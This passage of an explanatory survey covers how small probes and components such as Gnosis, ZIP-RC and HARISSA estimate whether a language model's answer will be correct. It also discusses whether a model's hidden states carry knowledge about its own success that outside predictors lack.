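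With Qwen2.5 14B, the method took about 0.3 seconds per maths question, while methods that need at least one full answer took 10 to 181 seconds. Its AUROC on these questions was 0.67, close to the 0.69 of the best full-answer method. The gap was wider on trivia, where the best full-answer method scored 0.78 and this one scored 0.72. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether, as a compromise, a short opening stretch of the answer can replace the full text.

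A rough comparison suggests that training a probe can improve predictions. On trivia, Internal Confidence scored 0.69 for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe scored 0.80 for the version without chat training. The model versions, prompts and marking all differed, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

Internal Confidence also needed some marked questions in one case, when the questions invited common misconceptions. The last layers predicted success poorly there, and for Phi-3 and Llama the usual probability of "yes" tended to be higher when the model was going to be wrong. Chen and colleagues used 100 marked questions to find better layers, most of them near the middle of the network. That is not many fewer than the 160 that were enough for a trained probe to give reasonable results on trivia.

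## How can a small component judge an answer during or after writing?

A pre-answer estimate can only be so accurate, because it gives every attempt at the same question the same number. In the invented example of the four capitals, which the model named correctly in 10, 6, 3 and 1 of ten attempts, even the best possible pre-answer estimates have an AUROC of only 0.875 over the 40 attempts. They can't separate the six attempts that produced "Canberra" from the four that produced something else. A component that runs after the answer is written might be able to, because the hidden states then reflect the answer as well as the question.

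### The same question before and after the answer

In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the answer adds to what a probe can learn from the prompt. They fitted one linear probe to the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt and another at the last token of the answer. Their main model, Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions from two medical collections, MedQA and MedMCQA, and from BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles.

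The model answered each question in two modes, directly and after a long chain of thought. Even the direct answers included a short analysis before the chosen letter. On MedQA, direct answers averaged 565 tokens, compared with 4,723 for answers with the chain of thought.

Alkiek and colleagues tested the probes on the frozen backbone and again after fine-tuning it to make both hidden states better predictors of success. The fine-tuning trained thin matrices of added weights, like those in IntroLM. Unlike in IntroLM, these matrices also affect the answer's tokens, but the model's accuracy changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. The table compares the probes' AUROCs with those of a classifier that received only the question's text.

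| Questions and mode | Question text | Before, frozen | Before, fine-tuned | After, frozen | After, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, direct | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| MedQA, reasoning | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| MedMCQA, direct | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| MedMCQA, reasoning | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| BBH, direct | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
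| BBH, reasoning | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Averaged over the two modes, the fine-tuned probes scored 0.63 before the answer and 0.83 after it on MedQA, and 0.81 and 0.92 on BBH. Waiting for the answer helped less on BBH because the pre-answer probe was already good there. BBH mixes sixteen kinds of puzzle, and some questions are visibly harder than others. For example, tracking seven shuffled objects is harder than tracking three. Success on the medical questions depends more on whether the model has learned a particular fact, which is hard to tell from a question's wording.

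Much of the benefit of judging after the answer also depended on the fine-tuning. With a frozen backbone, the post-answer probe beat the pre-answer probe by 0.12 to 0.24 on MedQA, but by only about 0.02 on BBH. A linear probe on a frozen backbone may therefore gain almost nothing from the answer when the difficulty is already clear from the question.

The post-answer probe also scored higher than the pre-answer probe on every task for Gemma 4 E4B and Cogito v1 8B, two models from other families, though sometimes by only 0.03. Among Qwen3.5 models, the pre-answer AUROC on MedQA rose from 0.60 for the 2-billion-parameter model to 0.75 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The answer still added information for the largest model, whose post-answer AUROC was 0.85.

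Some of the gap may come from how researchers train pre-answer probes. Alkiek and colleagues labelled each training question by whether one sampled answer was right, so a question the model gets right 60% of the time was labelled 1 or 0 partly by luck. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) describes a pre-answer probe trained on soft targets, which are labels between 0 and 1. On questions about a supplied paragraph, this probe did about as well as a post-answer probe trained on right-or-wrong labels.

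That probe also uses more than one token. It learns a list of numbers **q** and gives the hidden state **h**ⱼ of each token the weight

exp(**q** · **h**ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(**q** · **h**ₖ).

It then applies a linear probe to the weighted average of the hidden states. If **q** · **h** is 2 for one token and 0 for two others, the first gets about 79% of the weight and the others about 11% each. For pre-answer estimates, this design significantly outperformed a linear probe with either kind of label. A good pre-answer probe can thus do as well as a simple post-answer one, at least when the prompt contains the material for the answer.

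### What becomes readable while the model writes

Besides hidden states and token probabilities, a model produces attention weights as it writes. Each layer has several attention heads, which draw information from earlier tokens. A head gives each of these tokens a weight, and the weights add up to 1. When the model writes "Canberra", one head might put most of its weight on "capital" and "Australia". An attention map is the table of one head's weights, with a row and a column for every token in the text.

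In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) compared these signals on Qwen3.5-9B. Their detector, BEATRICE, combines hidden states from one layer, statistics of the token probabilities and attention weights, and the size and effect of each layer's contribution to the hidden state. They trained it on questions that require combining several facts and tested it on similar questions and on three collections of simpler ones.

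The useful information was mostly in the tokens of the answer, even when the prompt included a passage with relevant facts. Hidden states were by far the best single signal, but the other signals correctly classified a third to a half of the answers that the hidden-state detector got wrong. Combining the signals helped only slightly, because nothing shows in advance which one to trust when they disagree. Without supplied passages, the AUROC on the familiar kind of question rose from 0.834 with hidden states alone to 0.839 with the combination. On the other three collections it rose by 0.007 to 0.019.

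BEATRICE did better than most methods that compare ten additional answers, except on trivia questions without supplied passages, where the best of those methods scored 0.92 and BEATRICE scored 0.87. The model answered 71% of those questions correctly, so agreement among its answers is a good sign there that an answer is correct.

### How Gnosis turns an answer into one number

A probe on the last token can use only the information the backbone has encoded there. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces Gnosis, a component that uses the whole text instead. Gnosis leaves the backbone frozen and has about 5 million parameters, which adds about 0.3% to a backbone with 1.7 billion parameters.

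Suppose the question and answer together have 12,000 tokens. Gnosis takes the final layer's hidden state, which is a list of numbers, for each token. It pools these 12,000 lists along the text into 192, so each summarises a stretch of about 62 tokens. It also takes attention maps from one layer in five and shrinks each 12,000-by-12,000 map to a 256-by-256 grid, as one would shrink a photograph.

Two small networks, called encoders, then process the two kinds of data separately. The hidden-state encoder treats the 192 lists as a time sequence. Filters of different widths slide along the sequence and detect local patterns, such as an abrupt change between neighbouring stretches. An attention step updates each stretch using information from all the others, and a learned weighted average, similar to the one in the attention probe above, combines the results into one summary list.

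The attention encoder first describes each shrunken map by a short list of features. Some come from an image-recognition network. Others are fixed statistics, such as how widely the head spreads its weight and how much of it stays on nearby tokens. Gnosis arranges these descriptions in a table according to the layer and head they came from, mixes information along the rows and columns, and condenses the table into a second summary list. The estimate is

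estimate = σ(g(**z**ₕ, **z**ₐ)),

where **z**ₕ and **z**ₐ are the summaries of the hidden states and the attention maps, and g is a small gated network. "Gated" means that some of its numbers multiply others, so the weight it gives to each summary can vary from answer to answer.

After pooling, every list and grid has the same size whether the answer has 500 tokens or 24,000, so the encoders always do the same amount of work. Ghasemabadi and Niu measured a delay of about 25 milliseconds with the maximum answer length set to either 12,000 or 24,000 tokens. They compared this with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, a separate language model trained to score answers. The reward model has to process the entire answer again, which took 930 milliseconds at the shorter limit and 2,465 at the longer one.

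But the pooling must still start from the full attention maps. A map for 12,000 tokens has 144 million entries, and many fast implementations of attention never store such maps. Adding Gnosis to an existing system could therefore add more overhead than the 25-millisecond figure suggests.

Training is cheap because the backbone doesn't change. Ghasemabadi and Niu had each backbone answer about 14,000 competition mathematics problems twice and 40,000 trivia questions once. They marked the answers with a program and trained Gnosis with the same logarithmic loss used to train linear probes. For the largest backbone, GPT-OSS-20B, generating the answers and training took about 12 hours on two data-centre processors and cost about $25.

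### How well Gnosis recognises wrong answers

The tests used recent mathematics competitions, new trivia questions from the TriviaQA collection, and MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions in 14 subjects that was not used in training. The table gives AUROCs for two of the backbones. The probe is a small network applied to the hidden state of the final answer token.

| Backbone and estimator | Mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
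|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, probe on one token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8B reward model | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Gnosis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Gnosis beat the probe by 9 to 16 points on Qwen3-1.7B, and its expected calibration error was about half as large. Its lead over the reward model is harder to interpret because the reward model learned from preferences between answers, while Gnosis trained on right-or-wrong labels for mathematics and trivia questions much like the test questions. On MMLU-Pro, where Gnosis did not have this advantage, it was still 4 points ahead of the reward model.

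Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger commercial model from Google, did better than Gnosis in some cases. It scored 0.92 to Gnosis's 0.85 on mathematics problems answered by GPT-OSS-20B, and was also ahead on MMLU-Pro for that backbone and on trivia for Qwen3-1.7B (0.90 to 0.87). A strong judge can work through a problem or recall a fact itself, whereas Gnosis has no knowledge of its own and relies on signs of error in the backbone's activity. These signs may be weaker in a more capable model, but one large backbone from a different model family is too little evidence to tell.

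The scores also leave out every response without a valid final answer, which was 7% of the mathematics responses for Qwen3-1.7B but 36% for Qwen3-8B. Leaving these out is reasonable, because a program can recognise a missing answer without a self-assessment component. But it means the scores measure how well Gnosis recognises wrong answers, which are only some of the model's failures.

To test which parts of the component matter, Ghasemabadi and Niu trained versions for Qwen3-1.7B with parts removed. On mathematics, the hidden-state encoder and the attention encoder each scored 0.92 alone and 0.95 together. On trivia, the hidden-state encoder scored 0.87 alone, and adding attention did not help. Averaging all the hidden states and then applying a small network scored only 0.82 on mathematics, so the component's gain over a simple probe comes from how it processes the sequence, not just from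 having access to more of it.

The attention encoder needs detailed maps from several layers. Its score dropped from 0.92 to 0.68 when the maps shrank to 64 by 64, and to 0.64 when it used only the first and last layers. Even detailed attention maps may work poorly in other models. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a trained probe on attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, scored 0.73, while a probe on the hidden states of its best layer scored 0.96. A linear probe on the last layer scored 0.62, which suggests that Gnosis might also gain from using hidden states from earlier layers.

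### Judging the answers of related models

Ghasemabadi and Niu also used the component trained for Qwen3-1.7B to judge answers from larger Qwen3 models, without further training. On answers from a 4-billion-parameter reasoning version, the component scored 0.93 for mathematics, 0.86 for trivia and 0.81 for MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.96, 0.89 and 0.82 for a component trained specifically for that model. They report that the transfer works best between models that write in a similar style and less well between reasoning models and ordinary chat models.

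They take this as a sign that errors leave similar traces in models of different sizes, but another explanation is more likely. A component built for the small model can't take the larger model's hidden states as input, because they are lists of 2,560 numbers instead of 2,048. Presumably the small model processes the larger one's answer as text, and the component uses the small model's hidden states. If so, much of the evidence must be in the text itself. The system would also have to run the small model on every answer, which takes far longer than the component's 25 milliseconds.

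### Stopping an answer that is going wrong

A system can save the most computation by recognising a failure before the model finishes its answer. Gnosis can process an unfinished answer in the same way as a finished one because it pools text of any length to the same size. Although it was trained only on complete answers, Gnosis did as well on mathematics with the first 40% of each answer as the one-token probe and the reward model did with the complete text.

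In use, though, nobody knows when an answer is 40% complete. A stopping rule would have to apply after a fixed number of tokens, when some answers are nearly finished and others have barely started.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* describes a test of whether a model's hidden states from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning can predict success, using only answers that had not yet stated a result. A looped model passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. The hidden states predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, but the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the required proof alone reached 0.686. Adding the hidden states to such features of the question raised the AUROC by about 0.05. The gain was as large when the comparison also included the hidden state from the end of the prompt, so the opening of the reasoning did contain new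 information.

The same study compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which no pre-answer estimate can tell apart. Across 73 such pairs, a probe on the early hidden states scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for token probabilities and question features. Part of the signal may come from timing, because in a second set of 237 pairs, the right answer reached its conclusion later than the wrong one in 78% of cases. The probe may therefore have been detecting that the model was about to answer too soon, which would still be useful. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also applies its probe during the reasoning, because pre-answer probes had done poorly on mathematics.

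### A forecast with every token

Gnosis produces an estimate on request. In *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025) describe a method that produces an estimate with every token and adds nothing to the forward pass. They call the general method ZIP and the version that predicts reward and cost ZIP-RC.

A language model's last step computes a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts these logits into probabilities. The vocabulary usually has some entries that no text uses. ZIP-RC uses the logits of these entries for a forecast and excludes those entries when the model chooses its next token, so they never appear in the answer.

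The forecast covers how good the finished answer will be and how many more tokens it will take. ZIP-RC divides both quantities into ranges and assigns one spare entry to each combination. If z(b, ℓ) is the logit for quality range b and length range ℓ, the forecast probability of that combination is

p(b, ℓ) = exp(z(b, ℓ)) / Σ exp(z(b′, ℓ′)),

with the sum running over all the combinations. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state. ZIP-RC is therefore a table of linear probes that happens to occupy unused space in the model's output.

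Here is an invented forecast with only two ranges for each quantity:

| | Finishes soon | Takes long |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 20% |
| Wrong | 5% | 25% |

ZIP-RC predicts a joint distribution, a probability for each combination of quality and length, because separate forecasts of the two don't show how they are related. Suppose an attempt has a 70% chance of being right, a 55% chance of finishing soon, and a 50% chance of doing both. If the system stops every attempt that takes long, it keeps a 50% chance of a right answer. Multiplying 70% by 55% gives about 39%, which is too low because the right answers in this example tend to be short.

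To train it, Manvi and colleagues collected about 100,000 solutions to mathematics problems, two for each problem from each model. At every token of a solution, the correct entry in the table is the one that matches how the solution turned out and how many tokens remained. "Reward" here is a trained verifier's score for the finished solution, which approximates its chance of being right. The loss at each token is

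−log p(b\*, ℓ\*) + α · KL(π ‖ π′).

The first term is small when the forecast gives a high probability to the correct combination (b\*, ℓ\*). The second term keeps the model's behaviour from changing by comparing the original model's next-token probabilities, π, with the retrained model's, π′. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the sum of π · log(π / π′) over all possible tokens, and is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The constant α, usually between 10 and 100, sets how strongly training penalises a change.

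With α at 10, the divergence settled at about 0.005, which is roughly the effect of changing a model's probabilities for Canberra and Sydney from 55% and 35% to 50% and 40%. That is small for one token, but such changes can add up over thousands of tokens. Without the second term, the model drifted away from its original behaviour.

This term is necessary because the main version of ZIP-RC retrains the entire model. Running it adds no computation, but preparing it takes much more than fitting a small component to a frozen backbone. Manvi and colleagues also tested ZIP-RC-Lite, which trains only the output step and freezes the rest of the model. The table compares the two on Qwen3-1.7B. Total variation measures how much of the probability forecast at the start of an answer is misplaced, judged against 256 attempts at each problem. It ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a completely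 wrong one.

| Measure | ZIP-RC | ZIP-RC-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation at the start | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Finished answers classified correctly | 88% | 71% |
| Share of wrong answers recognised | 82% | 12% |

The full version is good at judging a finished answer. Its forecast at the start is less accurate, with nearly half of the probability on the wrong combinations, though some of that may be only one range away from the right place. The frozen version misses 88% of the wrong answers. Its backbone may still contain the information needed to catch them, since Gnosis found a great deal of it in the same family of models. This suggests that a weighted sum of one token's final hidden state is often too simple to extract that information.

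### Choosing which attempts to continue

Many systems improve accuracy on hard problems by making several attempts and taking a majority vote. This wastes effort on easy problems, and the slowest attempt holds up the result. ZIP-RC uses its forecasts to decide, at regular intervals, which unfinished attempts to continue and whether to start new ones. For each possible set of attempts it calculates

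utility = E[best score] − β · (α · E[total tokens left] + (1 − α) · E[longest attempt left]),

where E stands for an expected value under the forecasts. Here β sets how much cost matters compared with accuracy. The α in this formula is separate from the one in the training loss and divides the cost between computation and waiting time. Once the attempts end, the system returns the one with the highest estimated score.

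The expected best score depends on how uncertain the forecast is. If every attempt is certain to score 0.5, a second attempt adds nothing. If each attempt instead has an even chance of scoring 0 or 1, a second one raises the expected best score from 0.5 to 0.75. Both forecasts have the same average, so a system with only a single confidence number could not distinguish them, even though another attempt is worthwhile only in the second case.

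Manvi and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B and two smaller mathematics models from Liquid AI, with 1.2 billion and 350 million parameters. ZIP-RC could use up to eight attempts. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B, with the computation for a single attempt set to 1. "All problems" combines AIME 2024 with three easier collections, most of them larger.

| Method | Cost | AIME 2024 | All problems |
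|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP-RC | 1.43 | 65.8% | 92.2% |
| Majority vote of three attempts | 1.40 | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Vote weighted by trained self-evaluation | 1.40 | 59.4% | 91.6% |
| Dropping attempts with a forecast below 0.4 | 1.33 | 43.3% | 88.9% |

The reported gain of up to 12% over majority voting is in percentage points and comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The two Liquid AI models also gained 11 to 12 points on it. Over all problems, the gains were 1.2 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.2 for the 1.2-billion-parameter model and 5.3 for the smallest. On Qwen3-1.7B, weighting votes by the model's own trained evaluations gave about half the improvement, so a good part of the benefit comes from having any decent estimate made after the answer.

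"Cost" in this comparison is nine tenths waiting time and one tenth computation, which suits a method that starts many attempts in parallel and abandons the slow ones. A company that pays for every token would weigh the two differently. Manvi and colleagues also report savings when only computation counts, but in that setting ZIP-RC-Lite performed poorly because it overestimated the uncertainty and started too many attempts.

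The last row of the table shows that using an estimate crudely can make results worse. On Qwen3-1.7B, dropping every attempt with a low forecast did worse than a simple vote, probably because low forecasts are normal on hard problems, so the rule may drop the only attempt that succeeded. The same rule did better than the vote on the 1.2-billion-parameter model, so its effect is hard to predict.

### Combining both estimates

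ZIP-RC updates one forecast throughout the answer, whereas HARISSA makes one decision before the answer is written and another afterward. It goes through the available methods of answering from cheapest to most expensive. If the pre-answer estimate for a method is too low, the system skips that method. Otherwise, the model writes an answer with it, and the system keeps the answer if the post-answer estimate is high enough or tries the next method if it isn't.

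With Qwen3.5-4B alone, HARISSA chose between a direct answer and a chain of thought. On MedQA, it answered every question directly, then reasoned about the 29% whose answers looked wrong. It got 85.7% right in an average of 33 seconds, compared with 86.2% in 81 seconds when the model always reasoned and 78.8% in 9.8 seconds when it never did. The pre-answer estimate played no part, because when Alkiek and colleagues tuned the system, the best setting never skipped the direct answer on any of the three tasks. Direct answers took little time, and the pre-answer estimates were too weak on the medical questions to justify skipping any.

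The pre-answer estimate was more useful when the system chose among Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. On MedQA, the system usually skipped the smallest model, which gets fewer than half of the questions right. With both estimates, HARISSA scored 81.8% in 11.6 seconds. It scored 75.5% in 13.3 seconds without the pre-answer estimate, and 77.3% in 10.1 seconds without the post-answer estimate.

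HARISSA scored 3 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter model alone but took 1.8 seconds longer. That model, without any estimates, scored 78.8% in 9.8 seconds. Alkiek and colleagues emphasise HARISSA's 12-point lead over two earlier systems that try the smallest model first and check its answer, but the 4-billion-parameter model alone was also more accurate and faster than both. On MedMCQA, HARISSA was 3 points less accurate than the 4-billion-parameter model and slightly faster. It did best on BBH, where it scored 91.3% in 8.1 seconds, compared with 87.3% in 9.8 seconds for the 9-billion-parameter model alone.

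Alkiek and colleagues also had all four models answer every question and picked the answer with the highest post-answer estimate. This scored 89.7% on MedQA, only 1.3 points more than always using the largest model, and took more than twice as long. A perfect choice among the four answers would have scored 95.3%. Each probe had been trained to separate one model's right answers from its wrong ones, which did not train it to choose between models that disagreed.

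## Does the component read the model's own knowledge or only the difficulty of the question?

Choosing between models that disagree requires information about each model, and a self-assessment component may have little of it. Suppose a probe gives Llama a 35% chance of naming the capital of Burkina Faso. The hidden state may show that Llama has failed to recall the name, or only that the country rarely appears in training text, so almost any model would struggle. The estimate is 35% in both cases, and the probe's AUROC doesn't distinguish between them.

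A self-assessment component can score well by recognising hard questions or odd-looking answers, without any access to what the model knows. Its training labels record which questions the model got wrong, so it can learn, for example, that Llama is weak on African capitals. A person could learn the same thing from those marked answers. An estimate can therefore be specific to one model without drawing on privileged knowledge, meaning information that is available only from inside the model. To demonstrate privileged knowledge, a component has to predict the model's errors better than an outsider who has the question and the model's record.

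### How much may the outsider spend?

The result depends on what we allow the outsider to do. Someone who can run an exact copy of the model can access everything in its hidden states, so no model has privileged access to itself compared with that outsider. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) solves this by limiting the outsider's computation. It counts a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about the model's internal states than any process that a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could use with equal or less computation. Only the amount of computation counts, so running the same calculation on less efficient hardware makes no difference.

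Song and colleagues were responding to a looser definition by Comşa and Shanahan (2025), under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. In their counterexample, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer.

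Their experiment used a different kind of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its tokens. Two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting was. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same sentence, and neither they nor the other models did better than guessing.

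*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) requires that an observer with only the model's input and output texts be unable to recover the information reliably, however much computation the observer uses. Song and colleagues' criterion, which limits the observer's computation, suits self-assessment components better, because developers choose between components partly by how much computation they need. It has to be extended somewhat, because it was written for information about internal states, and whether an answer will be right also depends on the world.

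One way to test this for pre-answer estimates is to compare two probes. One uses the hidden states of the model that will answer, and the other uses those of a different model of about the same size. Each probe needs one forward pass and a weighted sum.

### Reading the wrong model's hidden states

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes to predict whether Qwen would answer a question correctly, one on Qwen's own hidden states and others on those of Llama and Gemma. All these probes used the same questions and the same labels, which recorded whether Qwen had answered correctly. The researchers also trained a probe on an embedding model, which turns a text into numbers summarising its meaning and doesn't answer questions. They then repeated the procedure to predict whether each of the other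 two models would answer correctly.

Three of the five question sets, Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, test factual knowledge and contain about 24,000 questions in total. HotpotQA normally comes with passages to read, but Ashuach and colleagues left these out, so the models had to rely on memory. The other two sets are MATH, with 10,000 problems, and GSM1K, with 1,000 school word problems. The models could write out their working on both. The probes used the hidden state of the question's last token at every fifth layer, and the main results are AUROCs averaged over those layers.

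On the complete question sets, a model's own hidden states gave little or no advantage over other models' hidden states. In a version of the test that also allowed the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as an outside source, Llama's and Qwen2.5's own probes scored between 0.012 below and 0.002 above the best external probe on factual questions, and Gemma's own probe scored about 0.02 above it. But Gemma's hidden states were unusually good at predicting when the other models would succeed, so its lead may only mean that it represents questions well. On mathematics, the external probes did as well as or slightly better than the models' own.

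### How agreement can hide a signal

Ashuach and colleagues point out a flaw in this comparison. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a sign in Llama's hidden state that Llama will succeed is also a good sign that Qwen will. The probe on Llama can therefore predict Qwen's success well even if it has no information about Qwen and Qwen's hidden states contain information that Llama's lack.

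Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of the same 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 50, both are wrong on 30, and exactly one is right on each of the other 20. Two probes rate every question "high" or "low" to predict whether A will be right. One probe uses A's hidden states, and the other uses B's, which represent general difficulty better.

| Questions | Number | Rated high by the probe on A | Rated high by the probe on B |
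|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 50 | 43 | 45 |
| Both models wrong | 30 | 5 | 3 |
| Only A right | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Only B right | 10 | 3 | 5 |

With two possible ratings, the AUROC is

(1 + share of right answers rated high − share of wrong answers rated high) / 2.

A answers 60 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly. Of the 60 correct answers, the probe on A rates 43 + 7 = 50 high, and the probe on B rates 45 + 5 = 50 high. Each probe also rates 8 of the 40 incorrect answers high. Both probes therefore have an AUROC of (1 + 50/60 − 8/40) / 2, or about 0.82. A researcher who looked only at this number would conclude that A's hidden states contain no more information about A's correctness than B's do.

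On the 20 questions that divide the models, the probe on A scores (1 + 0.7 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.70 and the probe on B scores 0.50, which is chance, so the probe on A does have information specific to A. But it predicts general difficulty less well, and its lower AUROC on the other 80 questions, 0.85 against 0.90 for the probe on B, cancels out this advantage.

### A small advantage on facts and none on mathematics

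Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored their probes again, without retraining them, using only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A probe trained only on those questions could learn to detect whether the other model was right and give the opposite answer.

The table shows how much higher the AUROC was with a model's own hidden states than with the best external ones, averaged over layers. It again includes Qwen3-32B, both as a model to predict and as an external source.

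| Model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

In the main experiment, which did not include Qwen3-32B, the advantage was statistically significant for all three models on all three sets of factual questions. It also appeared when Ashuach and colleagues replaced the linear probes with small neural networks. There was no advantage on mathematics with either kind of probe.

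The reported factual advantage of about 5% appears to be a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score, not 5 points of AUROC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gain of 0.034 closes 6.8% of that distance, which implies that the best external probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. By the same arithmetic, the three smaller models' own probes scored roughly 0.50 to 0.57 on the factual sets. Using the best layer instead of the average widens the gap between the models' own probes and the external ones to between 0.03 and 0.08, but the models' own probes still score below 0.6. So the hidden states seem to contain some privileged knowledge about facts, but a linear probe can extract very little of it before the model answers.

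The comparison also puts the external probe at a disadvantage. If the probe on Llama gives any weight to signs of Llama's own success, those signs are misleading about Qwen whenever only one of the two models succeeds. The probe's score can then drop below that of Qwen's own probe even if Qwen's hidden states show only general difficulty. Ashuach and colleagues considered the simpler objection that these questions are just harder, and replied that difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the external probes' scores dropped more. But a misleading signal from the other model would also cause a larger drop. That drop would still be evidence that some model has private information about its own success, though not necessarily the model that the probe is predicting.

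The pattern across layers supports the view that the advantage comes from memory. The advantage was absent in the early layers, became reliable about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and grew towards the end, as expected if each layer adds to what the model has retrieved about the subject of the question. Models trained on different text may remember different facts, but the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem itself. On MATH, the advantage stayed near zero at every depth. On GSM1K, the external probes were often better, but this result is uncertain because there were only 142 to 216 questions on which the two models in each pair differed.

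Ashuach and colleagues also tested how much of a probe's success depends on the names and nouns in a question. They replaced each question with a sentence such as "This text discusses Canberra and Australia", ran the model on it, and trained probes on the resulting hidden states. On the factual sets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' lead over guessing, and on MATH they kept 76%. On GSM1K they did no better than chance, because a phrase like "savings account" doesn't indicate how hard a sum is. This control can't show whether a familiar name predicts success for any model or only for the model that knows it, but it does show that much of the signal doesn't depend on understanding the question.

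### Other evidence for an outside view

Ashuach and colleagues describe three 2025 studies that found little sign of privileged knowledge. Xiao and colleagues trained one predictor on the past answers of several models, and it did about as well as probes built for each model. Ashuach and colleagues' results on complete question sets agree with this, so the two studies disagree only about how to interpret the finding. Seo and colleagues attributed much of probes' accuracy to superficial patterns in the questions.

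Chi and colleagues found that a model's hidden states look the same when it retrieves a false fact as when it retrieves a true one. If so, the factual advantage reflects whether the model retrieves anything from its memory, not whether what it retrieves is true.

Commercial models provide a practical test of the outside view, because their hidden states are secret. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, ran each question through open-weight models and used their hidden states to predict whether other models would answer it correctly. It used about 9,700 questions from ten benchmarks for each of 11 models. Predictions from Qwen3.5-122B's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

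Qwen3.5-122B was the best of six open models for each of the 11 targets. This suggests that the probes mostly pick up features of the questions, which a strong model represents better. If each target's success depended mainly on its own peculiarities, different open models would probably work best for different targets. Mixing ten benchmarks also makes the task easier, because the benchmark a question comes from is a strong clue to its difficulty. In a separate test with nine models, Varshney and colleagues excluded Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, from training and then tested only on it. The average AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the best method based only on the question's text, so the hidden states still added some information.

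They also report that a different model's hidden states often predict success better than the target's own, a comparison that is possible only for open targets. This is weaker evidence against privileged knowledge than it seems. A 122-billion-parameter model that predicts the success of a much smaller one uses far more computation, so it isn't a fair competitor under Song and colleagues' criterion. When the target is a commercial model, the predictor is the less expensive of the two. Processing each question with the open model added only 0.76% to the cost of the answers, and a router based on the predictions answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 65% for the best single model.

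### What the visible text gives away

After the model has answered, an outside observer can use the answer as well as the question to judge whether the model is right. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write the conclusion of a logical argument. They trained probes on the models' hidden states to predict whether the conclusion was correct, and compared these probes with a classifier that used ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

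The probe and the ten features did about equally well, with AUROCs near 0.86, when a keyword rule marked the answers. When two strong language models marked them, the ten features scored 0.95 for a 4-billion-parameter model under strict marking, and the probe scored 0.82. The models usually failed in obvious ways, by writing fragments or half a conclusion. Even before the model answered, four features of the problem, including its number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success on new kinds of argument better than every probe. These numbers probably don't apply to a more capable model, which would make fewer obvious mistakes, but they show that a probe's score means little unless it is compared with the scores of simple features like these.

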